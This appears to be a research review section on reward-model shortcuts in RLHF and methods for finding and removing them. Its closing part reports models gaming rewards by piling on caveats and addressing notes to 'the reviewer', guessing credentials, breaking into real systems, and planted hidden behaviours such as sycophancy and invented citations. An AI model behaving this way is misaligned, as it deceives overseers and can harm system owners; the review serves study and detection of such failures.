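The improvement is large, but on the shoe reviews much of it may not come from removing s. The score rose from 31% to 60%, but a reward model trained on c and s together scored 55%, so the compressed representation alone accounts for most of the rise. Removing s did reduce a separate measure of reliance on the concepts from 0.42 to 0.15. In both tests the experimenters knew the spurious feature and supplied the surrogate, so the results are not evidence about unnamed features.

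### Keeping only what all labelers share

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for spurious features that nobody has named. It replaces the surrogate with several labelers whose rewards depend on different hidden variables. With z₁, …, zₙ for all the hidden variables, labeler k's reward is

Rₖ = Wₖ₁z₁ + … + Wₖₙzₙ + noise,

where some of the weights are zero. If one labeler relies on variables 1 to 4 and another on 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4.

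The guarantee requires at least as many independent patterns of weights as there are hidden variables, so 100 hidden variables would require at least 100 labelers with different priorities. The hidden variables must also vary in enough independent directions, and the weights must not cancel by coincidence. The shared variables are the wanted ones only if every labeler uses every wanted variable and no spurious variable sways them all. The theorem also assumes that the developer can observe each labeler's reward as a noisy number, whereas preference data usually contains only choices. Ng and colleagues' experiments do not cover this setting.

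The rule removes biases that only some labelers have. Every hidden variable in the model affects at least one labeler's reward, so these are rater biases in the sense used so far, and ordinary invariance learning can't reliably remove them. But the rule also removes any legitimate preference that even one labeler lacks. If experts check citations and other people don't, the rule removes citations from the reward. Ng and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that every labeler uses all the wanted features.

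That assumption becomes less plausible as the number of labelers grows. Suppose each labeler independently uses correctness with probability 99% and has a certain bias with probability 90%. With 40 labelers, the chance that all of them use correctness is 67%, and the chance that all of them share the bias is 1.5%. With 1,400 labelers, about as many as in PRISM, the chance that all of them use correctness is less than one in a million.

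The method also keeps a variable that labelers disagree about, as long as it affects all their ratings. If half the labelers prefer long answers and half dislike them, length has a nonzero weight for everyone and is kept. Flattery is kept too if it sways everyone. A developer could relax the rule and keep whatever most labelers use, but that would help only if legitimate preferences were more widespread than biases. If a third of labelers check citations and 90% respond to flattery, any threshold low enough to keep citations also keeps flattery.

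## Training on the features that should matter

A developer could specify the features that should count, such as accuracy or relevance to the prompt, and build training data around them, instead of keeping whatever all labelers share. The developer would then not need to name the unwanted features.

### Responses to the wrong prompt

The simplest feature that should matter is probably whether a response answers its own prompt. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) turns this into extra training data. For each preference pair, it adds both responses from each of two other prompts, chosen at random. The prompt then has six candidate responses, two of its own and four foreign ones, which form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In the eight pairs with one foreign response, the prompt's own response wins, even if raters had rejected it. The six pairs of foreign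 responses count as ties.

Foreign responses are as likely to be long as the prompt's own, so length doesn't predict which response is preferred in the 14 added pairs. If the longer response wins 75% of the original pairs, it wins only 52% of the enlarged set, counting a tie as half a win. For a reward model that uses only length, the best bonus for the longer response falls from 1.1 points to 0.07. The same is true of bullet points, stock phrases and any other feature visible in the response alone, whether or not anyone has named it. The information that the added pairs supply comes from the record of which response answers which prompt, which every preference dataset contains.

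The method raised a nine-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. On another benchmark, a policy trained on this model's judgments won 52.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 33.5% for one trained on the ordinary reward model's.

Because a reward model takes the prompt as input, it could learn to reward length only in responses that fit the prompt. It would then rank every added pair correctly and still favor the longer response in the original pairs. A policy nearly always writes responses that fit the prompt, so it would still be rewarded for length. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data removes the influence of features like length, but the proof relies only on the added pairs.

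This loophole is hard to close because rewarding accuracy depends on it too. Two essays about Spain, one accurate and one full of errors, tie when the prompt is about plumbing. To reward accuracy at all, the reward model must learn that accuracy matters only in relevant responses, and it can learn the same about length.

RRM also misses unwanted features that depend on the prompt. A response that agrees with one user may contradict another, so agreement can't be identified from the response alone. Agreement may even help show that a response belongs to its prompt, in which case training on the added pairs would reward agreement.

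### How Crome builds its training pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the wanted features in more detail. Its method, Crome, has four steps.

1. A language model reads a prompt and its two responses and lists five attributes that should determine quality. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
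2. For each attribute, the language model writes an improved version of the rejected response and a damaged version of the chosen one, with instructions to change nothing else. The improved version should beat its original, and the damaged version should lose to it. In the example, the version with damaged accuracy claims that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter.
3. Crome attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, and labels these pairs as ties.
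4. A filter keeps the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. The new reward model trains on these and the original pairs, about 3.5 times the original number in all.

Pairs with a winner have the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If the scores in a tied pair differ by Δ, the pair adds

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points.

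The third step corrects for imprecise rewriting. A rewrite that supplies missing details also adds words, so the second step alone could reward length as well as detail. Under an unrelated question, the details are useless but the extra words remain, so treating the two answers as tied gives no credit for length.

The instructions to the language model don't name any unwanted features. The method instead relies entirely on the model to identify what a good answer needs and to change one attribute at a time.

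### What Crome improved

For the conference version, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared Crome with RRM and ordinary training. They tested reward models that score one response at a time and pairwise models, which read two responses together and pick the better one. The benchmark reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways that shouldn't change the ranking, such as typos, paraphrases and stray code.

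| Test | Type of model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs from the training source | Scoring | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| | Pairwise | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | Scoring | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| | Pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | Scoring | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| | Pairwise | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

A developer who chose by accuracy on held-out pairs would have rejected Crome, although it was best on both benchmarks.

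The reWordBench results are the most relevant to unnamed features because no step of Crome's training refers to the benchmark's alterations, although the researchers knew about them. In one comparison of pairwise models, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, with a median gain of 5.6 points and an average of 9.1. Much of the average came from four kinds, three of which put a jailbreak text in front of a dangerous request. When the winning and losing programs each had the other's code appended, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM.

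The ties with unrelated questions contributed less to this robustness than their purpose suggests. On reWordBench, Crome led RRM by 9.2 points without them and by 8.1 with them, but on the unaltered RewardBench they raised its lead from 3.5 to 5.4 points.

Another kind of tie worked better on reWordBench. The language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the substance of the chosen one while keeping its original style, and the two answers are then labeled a tie under their own prompt. A reward model can't satisfy these ties by checking relevance first, so they close the loophole in RRM. With them, Crome's lead rose to 12.5 points on reWordBench but was only 3.4 on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten substance doesn't match perfectly, which would make some of the tie labels wrong.

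### The theorem behind Crome, and length

The 2025 version of the paper includes a theorem about learning from rewritten answers. It assumes that every attribute is coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The true reward is a sparse quadratic function of the wanted attributes, meaning a weighted sum of a few attributes and products of two attributes. The learned reward may also use unwanted attributes. Each rewrite flips one wanted attribute and holds the other wanted ones fixed. The theorem also assumes that no unwanted attribute is an effect of a wanted one, so the rewrite leaves the unwanted attributes unchanged.

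Among the reward functions that fit the data, the procedure picks the one whose weights have the smallest total absolute size. With k wanted attributes, ℓ unwanted ones and m rewritten examples, the error in the weights is roughly proportional to

1/k + √(log(k + ℓ) / m).

The number of unwanted attributes has little effect. With five wanted attributes, going from 100 unwanted ones to 10,000 increases the second term by only 41%. This is because a feature that is the same in both versions of an answer can't by itself explain why one is better.

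The theorem covers a reward model trained only on the rewrites, with the exact change in true reward as the label. Crome's labels show only which version is better, and Crome also trains on the original pairs, where length helps predict which response was preferred.

The last assumption is doubtful for length, since a more complete answer is usually longer. Suppose every rewrite that makes an answer complete also makes it long, so that both attributes always go from −1 to +1 together. If completeness has a true weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, the reward rises by 2. Weights of 0.5 each would predict the same rise, as would a weight of 0 on completeness and 1 on length. All three pairs of weights have the same total size, so the procedure gives no preference to the right one. A few rewrites that completed the answer without lengthening it would identify the right weights, at least with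 noiseless labels.

Srivastava and colleagues recognize the problem and give the example of length changing with clarity. They rely on the ties to correct it, but the ties leave the loophole described above. In the conference version, they leave formal guarantees to future work but report that length differences cluster more tightly around zero in the rewritten pairs than in the original ones. That is reassuring, although the comparison pools all the attributes, so shorter rewrites for conciseness could mask longer rewrites for completeness.

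Direct tests of length, a bias that was already well known, gave mixed results. On 761 RewardBench pairs where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, the ordinary pairwise model was right 63.5% of the time, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. But when Srivastava and colleagues trained policies on the models' judgments, the policy trained with Crome wrote responses only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary model. Its length-corrected win rate was higher, at 59.9% against 52.4%, so its responses did improve in other ways.

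### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose in their paper on factored representations, doesn't need a description of the wanted features. It compresses the reward model's internal activations, h, into two parts, c and n, and computes the score from c alone. Training has four aims:

- The score should predict the raters' choices.
- The part c should hold as little information about h as possible.
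- A decoder should be able to reconstruct h from c and n together.
- A second predictor, which sees only n, should be unable to predict the choices. It tries to do so, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

The raters' choices are the only outside signal that separates the two parts. Using them doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, but they can't distinguish accuracy from a shortcut when both predict the choices. The first aim favors putting a predictive shortcut into c, and the fourth favors keeping it out of n. The objective therefore tends to put the most predictive shortcuts in c, the part that sets the reward. Only the limit on information in c counters this, and it also limits wanted features. Ng and colleagues could prove more about a similar split because they supplied a recorded surrogate for the unwanted attribute.

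CausalRM nevertheless outperformed an ordinary reward model in experiments. On mathematics data from new sources, it predicted preferences with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model. On dialogue, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 89.6% of the new mathematics problems, compared with 83.1% for those trained with the ordinary model.

Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. A reward model that relied only on this phrase would be right on 80% of the training pairs. In the test data, the phrase appeared before 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones. Compared with training and testing on clean data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7.

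The objective alone gives little reason to expect this result, because the phrase was such a strong predictor. Compression probably explains much of the result, since InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it, lost only 4.0 points. Compression may discard a fixed phrase more readily than substance, but it might not discard another shortcut as readily.

InfoRM's results are also a reason not to rely on planted shortcuts as a test. In the mathematics experiments, the policy solved 66.9% of problems from the training sources before reinforcement learning and only 48.0% after training with InfoRM, while the reward kept rising. The planted phrase was in the dialogue data, so the comparison isn't direct, but the method resisted a known shortcut in one task and still failed badly in another. The two biases used to test CausalRM's invariance, length and the planted phrase,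 were also known beforehand.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, do name a wanted feature: the intent of the prompt. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a single response. Responses to the same prompt mostly share what the prompt asked for, while their styles differ and tend to average out. The reconstruction error s is therefore a rough measure of how far a response strays from the prompt. They then changed the reward model's loss to

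−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]),

where k sets the strength of the correction. The resulting reward is the ordinary one minus k times s.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder gave the original response a lower error than a restyled version in 87.7% of cases, but it distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take the chance-level result as a sign that the decoder adds information beyond the raters' choices. It also means that the decoder measures little of what made raters prefer one response to another.

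The extra information comes from knowing which responses share a prompt, as in RRM, and from the assumption that style is independent of the prompt. That assumption fails if coding questions usually get headings and other questions don't, because the decoder can then use headings to help identify the prompt. A policy could presumably also lower the error by repeating the question. Refusals of dangerous requests look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the chosen response has a much larger error than the rejected one. Their robustness tests covered longer, restyled and off-topic rewrites, all of which they had thought of in advance.

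### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model for answers about images should use the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that testing for this can expose shortcuts that nobody has named. They trained reward models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the same dataset and 68.1% on the other datasets. When they removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy within a dataset fell by only 1.2 points, so the text alone predicted the choices almost as well as the text and images together.

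The text-only models remained highly accurate on test sets where the chosen and rejected responses were equally long, so length wasn't the main reason for their accuracy. In one dataset, the rejected responses came from inserting invented details into good answers, which left traces in the text. A reward model trained on this dataset ranked 100% of that dataset's test pairs correctly, but only 47.8% of the pairs in one of the other datasets.

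The remedy is to train a text-only copy beside the main reward model and give each pair the weight

text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

Suppose the main model scores both responses in a pair equally, which gives a loss of 0.69. The pair's weight is 0.76 if the text-only copy scores the wrong response two points higher, and 0.16 if it scores the right one two points higher. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the text-only copy gets wrong. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within a dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%.

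The new weights also improved selection among 64 answers. On one benchmark, answers chosen by an ordinary reward model scored 39.9, below the 43.4 scored without selection. Answers chosen with the new weights scored 44.5.

This method resembles EIIL and the others that learn from a first model's mistakes, but it doesn't have to assume that the first model relies on the shortcut. The text-only copy can't learn to use the image because it never sees it. The developer supplies the missing information, which is that a proper judgment requires the image.

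Li and colleagues were looking for text-only shortcuts, but they didn't choose the particular ones in the tests. These came from differences between existing datasets, which makes the result better evidence about unnamed features than a test with a planted phrase would be. The method would still miss shortcuts in the images themselves, or in combinations of image and text. It also gives less weight to pairs where the text alone is a good reason to prefer one answer, for example because the other is incoherent.

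Reward models for text have no equally convenient part of the input to remove. A copy given only the response, without the prompt, could learn to use length, tone and semicolons, but it could also detect many factual errors. A method that discounted everything the copy learned would therefore discount accuracy too.

### Is the list of wanted features shorter and more stable?

The argument for specifying wanted features is that there may be few of them. Most questions need an accurate, complete and clear answer, while a policy can keep developing new unwanted behaviors. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the wanted attributes are far fewer than the unwanted ones, and that they would relate to quality in the same way if other raters judged the answers or other models wrote them. A list of wanted features could also leave out flattery even if every rater rewarded it, whereas invariance learning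 would keep that bias.

Some of their evidence supports this. When two language models each listed five attributes for each of 50 questions, they agreed on about 3.6 of the five on average. Crome also did more than copy its teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the lists and rewrites. Gemini scored 85.0% on RewardBench when it judged the responses itself, while the pairwise model trained on its rewrites scored 87.9%. With a weaker teacher, the pairwise model still scored 85.2% on RewardBench, but its score on reWordBench fell from 73.1% to 67.9%.

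But even a few named features can be very broad. "Accuracy" includes every fact that an answer might get wrong, and Crome's added pairs teach only the errors that the language model thinks to insert. A claim that greenhouse gases brighten the sky is easy to catch, but optimization will favor errors that the reward model doesn't notice, and the language model may never insert those. The original pairs also remain in the training data, with whatever flattery or other biases they reward.

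Crome depends on its list of attributes being right, and the list can be wrong. For a logic question about a baby dressed in pink, both language models listed confidence among the five attributes. The word may refer to confidence that the evidence justifies, but a rewrite that raises confidence could simply sound more assured, and raters already tend to overvalue that. When Srivastava and colleagues deliberately used a bad list that included emoji, length and formatting, accuracy fell substantially.

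Choosing the highest-scoring response also remained risky with a good list of the features that should matter. Srivastava and colleagues sampled several responses to harmful prompts and used a pairwise model to pick the best. As the number of samples rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model and, less steeply, from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

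## Searching a reward model for biases before it is used

A developer can also train a reward model as usual, search the finished model for shortcuts and correct the ones found, as engineers already do for length. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search with language models. Their method needs only the reward model's scores, and nobody has to list suspected features beforehand.

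### How the search works

The search looks for attributes, which are features of a response that a short phrase can describe, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'". It covers one topic at a time, because a reward model can have a bias on some topics and not on others. Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Adding lists to an answer changed its score by 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but raised the score by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

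For each topic, the search has five steps.

1. Language models write prompts on the topic, and six publicly available models answer them. The reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward models, so that it doesn't just repeat biases it has read about.
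3. Another language model rewrites answers to add each attribute, changing as little else as possible. An answer and its rewrite make a counterfactual pair, two responses that differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only.
4. The reward model scores both versions. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as a judge and picks the better one.
5. The search keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each, and steps 3 and 4 begin again.

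In total, the search can test 320 attributes per topic. For an attribute A, the two measurements are

reward gap = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)],
win rate = share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with A,

where a tie counts as half a win. An attribute is a bias if its reward gap is above zero and its win rate is below 50%.

During the search, only one language model does the rewriting, and it may change other things along with the attribute. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining attributes on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. They also removed duplicates by hand, along with attributes that people wouldn't mind.

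### What it found

Seven of the 20 topics produced a total of 17 candidates. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. The table shows six of these ten and two that failed this test. The reward gaps and win rates are averages over the three rewriting models.

| Attribute | Topic | Already present in sampled answers | Reward gap | Judge's win rate | Confirmed? |
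|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 0% | +1.16 | 2% | yes |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | 2% | +1.21 | 13% | yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's own consciousness | 10% | +0.79 | 12% | yes |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | Conspiracy theories | 33% | +0.56 | 22% | yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 6% | +2.82 | 21% | yes |
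| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 6% | +1.19 | 34% | yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python questions | 0% | +0.92 | 50% | no |
| Long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok videos | 30% | +2.54 | 26% | no |

The long bullet points failed because the result depended on which model did the rewriting. The gap was 6.37 points with the model used during the search, but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. The first model had presumably changed something else that raised the reward model's score.

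The bias toward quotations was a special case of a broader one that the search had not found. Each prompt in that topic asks about an event that never happened, and a typical rewrite adds a made-up statement from a newspaper editor or a game studio. After reading these examples, Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored invented details in general, so they wrote that attribute themselves and tested it. Invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2.52-point lead means a 93% chance that people would choose the answer with invented details. Wang and colleagues think this bias may be one reason why RLHF makes language models more convincing.

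Naming a bias doesn't always make it easy to remove. A developer could deal with triple spaces by deleting the extra spaces before scoring. Invented details may be harder to remove, like agreement with the user, which Fein and colleagues could not edit out cleanly.

### From a typing error to triple spaces

The search that found the triple-space bias began with a single typing error in one of the sampled answers. The language model in step 2 used it to propose the attribute "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Such errors lowered the reward by 0.40 points, but the search can keep an attribute that slightly lowers the reward if the judge rarely chooses answers with it. Here the judge chose the version with errors only 6% of the time. The next variation, repeated words, lowered the reward by 0.76. The one after that, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91, and the search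 then varied this attribute to get triple spaces.

None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so a search limited to features found in the samples would have missed them. Wang and colleagues also compared one, three and five rounds of testing, keeping the total at 320 attributes. Five rounds seemed to work best, but the researchers ran each version only once.

The bias is also a good reason to search by topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points on conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 on workplace emails. Averaged over all 20 topics, the gap was only 0.07, so a test that pooled the topics would have found almost nothing.

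### The judge as a source of information

Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this search, because the judge supplies information about what deserves reward that inputs and labels lack. For example, the invented comparisons of correct and confident responses fitted two different accounts of the raters. A counterfactual pair could state the same facts once in a hesitant tone and once in an assured one. If the reward model scores the assured version higher and the judge rates it worse, the search reports a bias, whichever account is true. The search can therefore also expose rater biases, which a perfect invariance method would keep.

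But the search can find only biases that the judge recognizes as bad. If the judge also likes an assured tone, the win rate rises above 50% and the search drops the attribute. This is a realistic worry because developers usually train judge models on human preferences too. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if it is capable and broadly shares human values, because people can see that the biases they list are undesirable. That is evidence that the reported biases are real, but it doesn't show which biases the judge missed.

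The judge also has to detect the fault. Invented details are easy to detect when the whole event is fictional, but much harder when the event is real and obscure, because the judge then needs to have the facts. A judge with no more knowledge than the reward model may miss many of the same errors.

Comparing answers in pairs can miss faults that matter only when repeated. Adding "Hope this helps!" raised an answer's reward by almost a full point, but the judge had no preference either way, so it didn't count as a bias. One such ending is harmless, but a policy trained on these scores might end every answer with it. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers were a similar problem. A judge might well find one mention of a goblin charming, and the mentions became a nuisance only when repeated. A developer could catch such cases by also reviewing attributes with a large reward gap and a win rate near 50%.

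### How much does the search miss?

The ten confirmed biases are evidence of the search's precision, the share of reported biases that are real. Recall, the share of real biases that the search reports, matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a reward model is safe to use. Recall is also harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a reward model's biases.

Wang and colleagues measured recall by planting biases. They chose three attributes that simple code can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They added a bonus to the reward whenever a response had the chosen attribute. They replaced the judge with the same reward model, with the bonus turned into a penalty, and added random noise to both scores.

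The language model in step 2 could propose the right attribute even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. The attribute's frequency in the sampled answers mattered more than the size of the bonus. Detection was best when many answers had the attribute and many didn't, and poor when the attribute was rare or nearly universal.

This is weak evidence about unnamed features. All three attributes are well-known biases that a language model might propose without looking at the scores, and success even with very noisy scores suggests that this partly happened. Each condition had only ten trials, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The test covered only the proposals in step 2, not the rounds of variation that led to triple spaces. Because the stand-in for the judge always penalized the planted attribute, the test can't show which biases a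 real judge would miss.

Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but that more biases probably remain, since only seven topics produced candidates. A developer could roughly estimate the total by running two independent searches. Suppose each finds ten biases and five appear on both lists. The second search then found half of the first search's biases, which suggests that it finds about half of all biases and that there are about 20 in total. Searches that use similar language models will tend to miss the same biases, so the true total would probably be higher.

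### Shortcuts that only an optimized policy produces

Poor detection of rare attributes is a serious weakness because the sampled answers came from ordinary released models, and attributes that are rare in those answers can become common during policy training.

Suppose a habit appears in one of every 10,000 answers from the starting policy, and answers with the habit score 10β higher than all others, where β is the drift penalty. If β = 0.1, this is a lead of one point, less than triple spaces earned. A sample of 500 answers has about a 5% chance of including the habit at all. But the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the habit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the habit appears in 69% of its answers. If policy training samples a million answers, the habit would appear about 100 times at the starting rate, giving the algorithm plenty of chances to reinforce it.

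A developer could narrow this gap by repeating the search on answers from a policy partly trained against the reward model, or on the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. Habits that optimization favors would then be common enough to notice. Each search would reveal only shortcuts the policy had already learned, so the developer would have to keep searching as training continued.

The search can also find biases that never affect a policy. Wang and colleagues note that some of their attributes may be so unlike what a policy normally writes that it would never learn them. Triple spaces could be one example. They still think these biases are worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones a policy will pick up.

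### Writing responses that the reward model gets wrong

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for misjudged responses directly instead of sampling and hoping. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's own scores to guide the writing. To produce bad responses with high scores, they first train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write what raters would reject. At each step, the method takes the k tokens (words or pieces of words) that this policy considers most likely to come next, and picks the one that maximizes

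r(x, text so far + token) + α log π₋(token | x, text so far),

where π₋ is the reversed policy and α sets the weight on fluent text. The score of an unfinished response is only a rough guide to its final score, but it is cheap to compute. To produce good responses with low scores, they start from a policy trained on the correct labels and steer it toward tokens that lower the reward.

They do this for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss. If the new response makes the reward model rank a pair incorrectly, they add the pair to the training data with the correct label and retrain the model. This increased the size of the training set by 10%, whereas their version of RRM made it eight times as large.

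The tests altered responses about harmful subjects by adding padding, using capital letters, repeating text or misspelling harmful words. REFORM's training method doesn't specify any of these alterations. Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although the retrained model did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, drops this small could be due to chance.

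REFORM was much better than simpler methods, such as random edits, at finding good responses with low scores. It was only about as good as those methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the kind a policy exploits.

Pathmanathan and Huang assume that the policy trained on the correct labels writes good responses and the one trained on reversed labels writes bad ones, so REFORM doesn't use a judge to decide which responses are good. In the experiments, they used language models to check this assumption but not to correct the labels used for retraining. Both policies learned from the same preferences as the reward model, so the labels contain no new information about what raters ought to reward. If raters like flattery, the first policy will write flattering answers, and REFORM will teach the reward model to score them higher. REFORM can still correct the reward model where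 it fails to follow the raters' preferences. Going further would require people to label the new responses, an option Pathmanathan and Huang suggest.

The REFORM paper also acknowledges that the method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them. A developer can retrain on the examples without naming the shortcut, but then can't easily check whether the shortcut is gone.

### Shortcuts written as code

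In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for patterns in the training data before asking whether a model uses them. They show a language model some training texts without their labels and ask it for surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They then run the code on the whole dataset and keep the patterns that predict a label both in one part of the data and in another part set aside for checking.

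A trained model doesn't necessarily rely on every pattern in the data. To test whether it relies on a particular one, UNMASK has a language model remove the pattern from texts without changing their meaning, then measures how much the trained model's prediction changes. Ten patterns predicted the labels in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Of the two classifiers tested, BERT relied on nine of these patterns and RoBERTa on six.

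To remove a shortcut, UNMASK runs the code again to divide the training data into groups, then retrains the model's last layer on an equal number of examples from each group. The table gives results for BERT on CivilComments, where Ravuru and Srivastava compare UNMASK with a published result for the same kind of retraining with hand-labeled groups.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
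|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0% |
| Single words that best predict the label, after the same statistical checks | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |
| Labels made by people | 70.1% |

UNMASK matched the hand-made labels without using data on which comments mention which identities. Six of its ten patterns contained identity words, covering six of the eight identities in the dataset, all except male and female. The ten most predictive single words were all insults. UNMASK's advantage depended on the correction method. With a different one, it scored 66.0% and the simple word list scored 69.3%.

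Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a preference dataset. They found length and formatting patterns in several parts of it, and headers predicted the preferred answer to factual questions. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. But a refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a developer who rebalanced the data to remove this pattern could make a reward model worse. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on these patterns.

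Like the search by Wang and colleagues, UNMASK gets its missing information from a language model, which it uses to determine what the task requires. UNMASK could easily find a link between semicolons and quality, even if no recorded variable tracked it. But code can't easily detect invented facts or a condescending tone, so Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that shortcuts that depend on meaning are a limitation.

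A model's internal activations might reveal shortcuts of that kind. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier trained on these features could detect when someone had manipulated the responses to reverse the reward model's ranking, but it was trained on three kinds of manipulation that the researchers had chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues also tried using sparse autoencoders to find unknown biases, with less success than their search.

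### Finding reward hacking during training

Developers can also watch for shortcuts while the policy is training. Much of this training now uses automatically scored tasks instead of a reward model trained on preferences, but a policy can exploit a badly designed score just as it can exploit a reward model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a model kept earning the part of its reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. The model had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. A search of ordinary answers might not have found this shortcut, since a few caveats often make an answer more honest.

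Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports another case found before release. Some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and related behavior then appeared in tasks outside training. Anthropic found the problem by screening training records for reward hacking. It then audited all the computer-use tasks and removed the affected ones from future training runs, though the model in the system card had already trained on them.

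Monitoring also misses cases. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its task environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. Anthropic later analyzed incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, and acknowledged that the most worrying behavior is still hard to find before release.

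Researchers can measure the recall of such audits by planting behaviors in a policy, as Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Several of these behaviors resemble the results of reward hacking, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations, and writing code that only appears to solve an impossible problem. An auditor doesn't know which behavior a model has, but the researchers had to describe each one before they could train a model to have it. A high score therefore wouldn't show how well the audit finds habits that nobody has thought of.
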